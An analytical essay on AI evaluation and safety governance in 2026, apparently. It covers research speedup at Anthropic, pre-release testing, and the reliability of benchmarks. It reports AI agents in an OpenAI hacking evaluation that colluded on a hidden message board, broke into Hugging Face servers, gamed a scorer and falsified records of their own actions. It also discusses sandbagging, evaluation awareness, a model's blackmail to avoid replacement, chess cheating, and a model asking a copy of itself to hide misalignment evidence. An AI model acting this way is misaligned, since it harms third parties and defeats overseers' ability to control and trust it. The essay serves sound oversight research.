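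So the steadiness of the general index is poor evidence about hacking or biology. A defender who wants to rely on a buffer for biological weapons needs a trend for the relevant laboratory skills, with enough data points to show how far individual models stray from it. The critics' example, a leap on ARC-AGI-3, shows that scores for some skills can rise from near zero to most of the maximum in six months, but not whether the skills needed for a weapon will improve as quickly.

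### Seeing an ability before it is common

Kapoor and colleagues suggest looking for the best performance an agent can achieve, regardless of cost, instead of its average performance. They gave an agent the long, messy, real task of building a simple iPhone app and getting it into Apple's App Store. People could step in when something unrelated to the skill being tested got in the way, and the researchers read the agent's logs closely instead of relying on a score. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 was spent on developing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

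The researchers told Apple four weeks before they published, because agents might soon submit apps in bulk. An app store is a low-stakes case, but the same method could give warning of a dangerous skill. If an agent can do something once, with help and a generous budget, many agents may soon be able to do it cheaply. In the formula, the first assisted success is a warning threshold set well below the dangerous level of capability, and the warning time is how long assisted success takes to become routine.

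Kapoor and colleagues concede that the method has weaknesses. A single success shows that a task is feasible but is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Results vary too much between runs to be used for ranking models, and an expert has to judge each result. The method also detects only the skills that somebody thought to test.

Forecasts of the overall pace have not been accurate lately either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has written extensively about AI speeding up AI research, expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, but reported one in November.

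### METR's review of Anthropic's pace

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about fifteen key staff. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

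METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty.

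METR gave reasons why it might be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make other growth look faster by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further very recently, and automating more of the research could speed up progress again. METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms would slow progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its view on this several times during the review.

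The public cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to say what kinds of evidence were missing. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speedup would give other developers a "roadmap". That concern is reasonable, but the cuts leave readers to take the central number largely on METR's word.

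Much larger numbers are also cited, but they measure different things. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, started from the same eightfold figure and assumed that the new code is as good as the old. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he is right, the pace of progress need not double, because research also needs experiments and computing power,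 and extra effort tends to bring diminishing returns.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this situation, which the company will consider met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it sees a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. METR found no sign of full replacement. Anthropic staff told METR's reviewers that AI mostly assisted them, and that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own. The dispute is therefore about the acceleration clause. METR had already criticized Anthropic in May for leaving acceleration short of full automation out of a risk argument.

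| What the acceleration clause requires | What METR found |
|---|---|
| Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall capabilities | 1.9 times on benchmarks; about twice in METR's judgement, possibly 1.3 or 3 |
| The comparison is with both the expected rate and the fastest rate over at least three model generations without significant AI help | The comparison is with March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow |
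| Automated research is plausibly a substantial cause | AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration |
| If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely | No bottleneck in sight for twelve months, with low confidence |

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR also reviewed the August Risk Report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by a factor of at least 1.5, and said that it had not met the threshold of a sustained doubling attributable to AI. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes models that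 Anthropic had not released.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and thought that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. The uncertainty is far larger than the gap between 1.9 and 2, so the policy's wording matters more than that gap. The policy requires only that automation plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. On both points, Cotra's reading fits the text better. A stricter reading would require AI alone to cause the doubling. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, that has not happened, because AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one.

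Anthropic's best defence is to challenge METR's baseline. The policy requires a comparison with the company's fastest extended progress without significant AI help, but METR used an average over nineteen months. The ratio would fall if some earlier run of three model generations went faster than that average. It could also rise, because Anthropic's staff were probably already getting some help from Claude in 2025, and a baseline without that help might be slower. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

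The answer affects every other threshold in the policy because, as Anthropic explains there, faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. In a footnote, it gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth. The sixfold buffer from 2023 would last just under ten months at the normal pace and just under five at the doubled pace. Three of the unreleased models that METR examined finished training between July and October. If Risk Reports come every three to six months, the company could develop and replace a whole generation of models internally between reports.

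This could happen without any single model surprising the people who trained it. Zvi observes that an outsider who looks only at released models can still argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. That is much harder to argue when internal models are included, and the same year then looks like a steeper slope.

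## Whether tests before release come too late

Testing a product shortly before it goes on sale makes sense when the main danger comes after the sale. Carmakers crash-test their cars, and toy companies check for parts that a child could choke on. Much of AI governance takes the same approach and treats release as the deadline for test results. This works for misuse by customers, because a novice who wants help with a pathogen cannot get it from a model that only the developer's staff can use. A test in the last week before release can still be in time to address that risk.

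METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains where the comparison fails. A thief can steal a model as soon as it exists, and an employee can misuse it. The model may also pursue unintended aims while it is helping with research, or even while the developer is still training it. METR's examples include sabotaging further research and copying itself off the company's hardware. A test just before release cannot prevent what has already happened. METR points out that society requires strict security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology, long before anyone deploys the results.

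Training is also harder to reverse than release. A developer can withdraw a public model or stop using an internal one, but the stored copy is still worth stealing.

METR still thought tests before release were probably necessary. It wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to secure a model's weights before building a more powerful model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommended that frontier safety policies explicitly cover internal deployment, including tests for scheming before a company starts using a model itself.

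*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter, argues that virtually every AI bill in Congress is about evaluating models before release, although companies often use their most capable models internally for months before that. If abilities double every four months and a company uses each model internally for four months before releasing it, its staff are working with models about twice as capable as its latest release.

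A test at release can also be too early. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests testing at intervals throughout a model's life. Testers would test the model again when it beats the previous best during training or deployment, when the developer adds something like web search or fine-tuning, and when outsiders discover a new way to get more out of existing models. UK AISI offered this idea to start a discussion, not as a recommendation.

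### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security holes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company runs such tests with reduced safeguards to see the most a model can do. Most of the trouble came from a research model OpenAI trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, accounted for about 5% of the agents involved.

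OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal system.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, who exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents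 wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and stayed out of it. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% quickly joined.

The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

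OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. The dates below come from its summary and accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of the message board |
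| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI system | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
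| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored | OpenAI informed Hugging Face, and told the public a day later |

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents a week after it ended. By then, Hugging Face had detected and analysed the intrusion, largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

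OpenAI had software that reads models' reasoning and flags misbehaviour, and ran it on many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI claims that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company is judging its own system with hindsight. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and staff had already seen warning signs on three occasions. On 27 June they knew which evaluation was responsible and let it continue.

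### Six days to investigate

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises but then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The extra time let them expand their set of transcripts of the agents' work from about 285 to about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board.

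The investigators concluded that the agents had together achieved things that probably none of them would have managed alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified part of the record of their own actions. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones, which is a problem for any evaluator who relies on transcripts as evidence.

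The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards were effective, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The investigators also could not run the main model themselves. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. The Decoder reported that METR has acknowledged a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

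Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during evaluations in 2026. OpenAI reported two more incidents at outside testing companies, in which its models reached the public internet during hacking tests with reduced safeguards. The testing companies identified both incidents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

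### What the incidents are evidence for

Critics take these incidents as proof that tests at release miss the real risk. They are right about the Hugging Face attack, as Apollo Research conceded in September. The model mainly responsible would never have had a release test, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

A test under release conditions might also have been falsely reassuring. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Those protections are useful for customers, but they were not in place when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

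Critics also say that testing is hazardous, and the evidence again supports them. OpenAI took highly persistent models, removed some of their safeguards, told them to hack something and gave many of them tasks they could not complete. But the same behaviour had appeared outside hacking tests. OpenAI traced the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not open a protein database file and left a note asking other agents for it. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet. Cancelling the hacking tests would therefore have removed one dangerous setting but would not have changed the training runs.

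People who want development to stop can reply that this strengthens their case, because ordinary training is hazardous too. The case for a halt depends on whether developers can contain and monitor their models well enough to continue. One failure in a poorly monitored system shows that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate in July, but it is weaker evidence about how well better precautions would work.

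Defenders conclude that testing has to start earlier, and OpenAI's later analysis gives them some support. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly communicated without permission and probed the systems around them. Anyone who had looked for this in the training records might have seen it before July. However, OpenAI found the trend after improving its monitoring software with knowledge of exactly what had gone wrong, so an evaluator in June would have had more difficulty finding it.

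Defenders also say that evaluators found out what happened, which is only partly true. The investigators explained what the agents were trying to do and how they worked together, which is valuable. But before the outside investigation began, Hugging Face had detected the attack and OpenAI had identified its own agents as the source. The two incidents at outside testing companies are better examples of evaluators noticing a problem themselves.

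OpenAI has since added automatic alerts to its monitoring. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule might have helped more on 27 June than another evaluation, because staff already had the information.

### What earlier testing would cost

A few days before the attack, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposed that outsiders examine how a model develops during training. They could test intermediate versions (checkpoints), inspect the training data and tasks, or review a log of what the developer changed whenever it saw something worrying.

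Apollo Research is mainly concerned about scheming. It argues that the final version of a scheming model can escape detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and people cannot understand its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior. An earlier version might still be detectable. The log matters because a developer that sees alarming reasoning may train the model on examples with nicer-looking reasoning. After enough of this training, the final model may look harmless because the developer has removed the evidence, perhaps unintentionally.

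Apollo Research thinks scheming is much easier to see during training, but it is very uncertain about this. It also intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the answer. The Hugging Face incident does not settle the matter, because the agents' behaviour was visible to anyone who looked, whereas Apollo Research is worried about a model that hides its behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

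Developers' most obvious objection is the risk to their trade secrets. A competitor could use a large quantity of a model's raw reasoning to help copy the model, but evaluators can work on the developer's own computers, with strict limits on how much data they take out. Algorithmic ideas are harder to protect, because some fit in a sentence and an evaluator cannot forget them. To protect these ideas, developers would have to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements, as companies already do with financial auditors.

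Testing during training also takes time. UK AISI estimated that a quick round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. A standard round with some manual work takes another one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests take several weeks. At that rate, standard tests of five checkpoints would take five to ten weeks, unless several teams worked at once.

Apollo Research doesn't expect this to delay releases, because the assessments can run alongside training. That is true as long as nobody waits for the results. If a checkpoint might be dangerous and testers need two weeks to find out, the developer can either keep training it during those weeks or leave expensive computers idle. An assessment that never makes the developer wait may provide useful knowledge, but it cannot stop a dangerous training run before the danger grows. Apollo Research accepts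 this limitation for the early stages, when it would rather develop the methods than tie them to release decisions.

More tests also need more computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that people who evaluate frontier models were already struggling with the pace of development and soaring computing costs. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of their reasoning during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. OpenAI says its response to the incident, including a pause in some training, has come at significant cost and delayed its research.

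Testing earlier could even increase the danger. Every extra hacking test with safeguards removed gives agents another chance to escape, and an intermediate checkpoint may not have finished its safety training. Reading the records of training that is happening anyway carries much less of this risk. A cautious developer would therefore start with the records and run more hacking tests only once it trusted its containment.

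Even a well-run assessment during training can miss the relevant model. Apollo Research defined its proposal as an examination of the training that leads up to a release. Read literally, that definition would have excluded the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. Apollo's September call for embedded evaluators could close that gap if the evaluators get enough access, but Mother Jones considers their access at OpenAI too limited so far. METR (2025) had planned a different solution, in which evaluators periodically assess the risk from a whole company instead of a single model, which can include models the company never intends to release.

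## Whether the science of measurement can mature in time

Evaluators who start earlier or examine a whole company have more chances to notice something, but people still have to decide how much to believe a test that finds nothing. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the available test flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless. The test would pass 40 of the dangerous models and 760 of the harmless ones, so a pass lowers the regulator's estimate from 20% to 5%. If the test flagged only 40% of dangerous models, 120 of them would pass, and the estimate after a pass would be about 14%.

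In general, if *p* is the starting probability, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

P(dangerous, given a pass) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

A second test helps much only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If a model passes two independent tests that each detect 80% of dangerous models, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 1%.

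Critics and defenders can both accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about the detection rate and about whether anyone can know it. To show with 95% confidence that a test catches at least 80% of dangerous models, a tester would have to run it on fourteen models already known to be dangerous and catch every one. Testers don't have fourteen models known to be able to guide a novice to a biological weapon, so they have to judge the detection rate indirectly, from the ways a test can miss a dangerous model.

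### How a test can miss a dangerous model

Weak elicitation is the most ordinary reason a test understates a model's ability. When METR (2026) switched to new software for running its tests, it compared the old and new systems on the same tasks. It measured the time horizon of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at 94 minutes on the old system and 78 on the new one. The difference is small compared with GPT-4 Turbo's improvement on memory flaws, but it shows that even expert testers can unintentionally miss some of a model's ability.

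Better elicitation depends partly on money. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a compiler. Kapoor and colleagues point out that nobody can repeat such a run hundreds of times, so benchmarks use small budgets and can understate what a model would do with a large one. When testing for misuse, testers mainly need to outspend a likely attacker. The attacker in Karnofsky's example had $50,000, which a well-funded tester can match.

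Money helps less against sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes two experiments on it. In the first, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge, and it did. In the second, Apollo Research gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics but warned it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

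Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI object that the first result may show only that models follow instructions. That is a fair objection to the claim that models sandbag of their own accord. But instructed sandbagging is useful for estimating a detection rate, because evaluators can try to pick out the instructed models without being told which ones they are.

Evaluation awareness became a practical problem in 2025. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) recalls that in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 3.7 remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works, then studied an early and a late version of an experimental OpenAI model from one long reinforcement learning run. The rate of such remarks rose from 2% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one, which also searched its files for the script that would grade it.

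The 20.6% figure comes from one experimental run and counts only recognition that the model wrote in its reasoning. The model may have recognised other tests without mentioning it, and may have recognised some tests without changing its behaviour.

Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning to find out whether awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks elsewhere. A tester who relied on the original transcripts in the first group would therefore have missed nearly half of the misbehaviour. The effect was partial, though, and Hobbhahn says he doesn't fully know why.

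In the same project, the researchers filtered these remarks out of the material for the first stage of safety training, but the remarks still became more common as training went on. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy might just make awareness harder to see.

All this undermines tests of what a model chooses to do more than tests of what it can do. A model that recognises a chemistry exam still has to know the chemistry to score well, so the score is misleading only if the model also holds back. This is one reason Hubinger could trust behavioural tests of capability and still doubt behavioural tests of alignment.

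Finally, a test may not measure what it claims to. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), which cites that example, divides an agent test into writing the tasks, simulating the users, and judging the results. If these stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the whole test preserves at most 42%. Caban calls this calculation a heuristic. Of the 55 papers in his survey, 26 did not report whether their graders agreed more often than they would by chance, though he chose the papers partly to illustrate known failures.

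Caban also cites an analysis of nearly 195,000 public benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. METR and Apollo Research test for some of these abilities, but a developer that relied on public benchmarks would have no detection rate for any of them.

### Scheming research and the talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". The press and many scientists were thrilled. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a series of demands for an orange, and that the trainers had been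 prompting Nim without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in work on scheming. They object to its reliance on anecdotes, to missing hypotheses and control groups, to vague theory, and to language that attributes intentions to a model without good evidence. One often-repeated story is that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely claimed to be blind. People who repeat it usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

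Another study reported that models cheat at chess. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, and these may simply have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues also criticise experiments that tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and then to shut itself down. A model given contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

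The paper calls for better methods on the grounds that the risk of scheming deserves to be taken seriously. Some readers drew stronger conclusions from it. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that it exposed a method "effectively designed to grab headlines". José Orallo, who studies evaluation at Cambridge, thought the whole field was in disarray.

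The criticized researchers defended their work. Aengus Lynch led an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being replaced. He acknowledged that his team had closed off the harmless options one by one because it wanted a shocking demonstration, but said the model could still have accepted being replaced. Hubinger, who also worked on the study, said the team had always presented it as a stress test. Ryan Greenblatt felt that critics were lumping his work in with weaker studies, and the UK AISI paper had in fact praised the control condition in his best-known experiment.

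Much of this quarrel is about two different claims. Lynch's demonstration supports the claim that a model can choose blackmail under pressure, and one clear case is enough for that. But a regulator usually needs to know how often a model would do such a thing in ordinary use, and Summerfield and colleagues are right that a scenario built to produce blackmail is almost no help in estimating that.

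They also criticise a study that credits models with evaluation awareness for being able to tell transcripts of tests from those of ordinary conversations. A model that can do this may not notice when it is being tested itself. The objection is weaker against Apollo Research's experiments, where the model itself raised the subject of being tested and its behaviour changed when researchers edited the remark.

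Evidence from 2026 has weakened the suspicion that models misbehave only in scenarios designed to make them misbehave. Nobody scripted the attack on Hugging Face, and no researcher steered GPT-5.6 Sol towards the incidents OpenAI reported to METR, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. These are individual cases, and they don't show that models pursue hidden long-term goals.

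### How the main instruments have fared

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely cited measure of AI progress. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take a human at least eight hours, up from 14. METR had timed humans on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. With the new set, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because the tasks had changed.

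Within weeks METR (2026) described the new set as "nearly saturated". On 8 May it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In March, METR (2026) had considered the effect of errors in the task lengths. One approach suggested that correcting for them would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

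The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. METR (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, against roughly two hours for software. A regulator can't assume that the horizon for laboratory work is closer to the software figure.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different kind of failure. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method, and it detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR's estimates of 11, 71 and more than 270 hours all come from the same runs, scored by different rules. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared this spread to a scale that reads 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. The 71-hour estimate excludes the runs with cheating, which left METR with no data on several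 of its most informative long tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

METR normally scores cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how well a model does its assigned work but is less suitable for judging danger. A model that finds a hole in the test environment has shown some skill at finding holes, which may be exactly the skill a hacking evaluation is meant to measure.

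METR took some comfort from how obvious the misbehaviour was, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it means that a clean result is reassuring only if other evidence explains why it is clean. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot provide that evidence.

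When outsiders can inspect a benchmark's questions, they can find its flaws, as OpenAI did with the coding benchmark SWE-bench. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix real faults in open-source software, and its fixes are checked automatically. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It abandoned that set in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), after an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the checker required a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

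That makes about 82 bad problems out of 500. A model that hadn't seen the answers could therefore score little more than 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. All the leading models OpenAI checked could also reproduce some of the official fixes or problem descriptions, which they must have seen in training.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Even by the audit's lower count of broken tasks, only 73% were sound, so a model that scored 80% must have passed some of the broken ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already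 dropped the benchmark after finding models that copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Of these faults, memorised answers make a model look stronger than it is, while overly strict checks make it look weaker. The strict checks are the bigger problem for a safety decision because they lower the detection rate.

In biology, the best way to measure how much AI helps novices is a laboratory trial with human volunteers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this kind, with 153 participants. The researchers registered their statistical plan before they knew which group each participant had been in, and they used independent adjudicators. The design was about as careful as any in the field, yet the result is consistent both with AI giving no help and with it giving substantial help.

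A trial of this size can't settle the matter when success is rare. Suppose 5% of novices could complete a procedure alone and AI help doubled this to 10%, the level above which Karnofsky would call the chance substantial. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. Developers had also replaced the models tested in this trial by the time it was published in February 2026.

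### When "it can't do that" stops working

In January 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported the prediction and some early signs that it might come true. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

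Shlegeris proved right about biological weapons within months, when Anthropic gave up the argument by switching on its precautionary safeguards in May 2025. For hacking, the argument lasted longer at the highest level of danger, because OpenAI did not declare a model Critical until September 2026.

In late 2025, METR argued that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was not capable enough to pose a risk from automated AI research. In June 2026, it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but METR's measurements were no longer good enough to show this.

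Once a model can do harm, its developer has to show that safeguards would prevent that harm. One method is a control evaluation, in which people, often with AI help, play the part of a malicious model and try to get past the safeguards. Shlegeris compares this approach to that of a bank, which assumes that some tellers are dishonest and makes theft difficult for all of them.

This avoids much of the trouble with sandbagging and evaluation awareness, because the result doesn't depend on the tested model behaving naturally. But it assumes that the people playing the model can think of whatever the model would, and that assumption gets weaker as models improve. In 2025, METR's Lawrence Chan said the field was "not at all" ready to rely on tests of safeguards.

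### Whether testers can keep up

The case for pessimism has a formal version in Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They write a model's score *s* as

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

where *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* is systematic bias (from leaked answers, for instance), *ε* is random noise and *B* is the validity of the benchmark. As *B* falls, the noise grows. A question contributes most to *B* when its difficulty is close to what the best models can just about manage, and it contributes less if its answer has leaked. Better models therefore use up a fixed set of questions from the easy end. Replacing them takes experts who are scarce, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises faster and faster with difficulty. They also argue that companies will invest too little in good benchmarks, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

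The argument fits coding benchmarks well but danger thresholds less well. A benchmark for ranking the newest models has to get harder as they improve, but a test for a particular danger can stay at the level where the danger begins. If every new model passes a good test of whether AI can coach a novice through making a pathogen, the test still works and shows that the models are dangerous. Tests of safeguards do have to keep up, because safeguards must hold against whatever the latest model can do.

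Several well-known tests had short useful lives.

| Test | Start | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench, correcting laboratory instructions | July 2024 | A model came close to human experts | 2 months |
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | METR declared values above 16 hours unreliable | 3 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | The best score reached 80.3% | 8 months |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 2023 | Models reached human level | Under a year |
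| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI stopped using it | 18 months |

This list is biased toward tests that wear out, because people seldom write about those that last. Judging whether testers are keeping up would require comparing how long each test stays useful with how long it took to build. If a test takes a year to build and stays informative for four months, testers need three in preparation at any time.

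They also have to aim far ahead. Suppose the best model manages 12-hour tasks, task length doubles every four months, and a test takes a year to build. By the time the test is ready, models will manage tasks eight times as long. For the test to stay useful for another eight months, its hardest tasks must be 384 hours long, 32 times the length the best model manages today. Timing one person on one such task would take almost ten working weeks.

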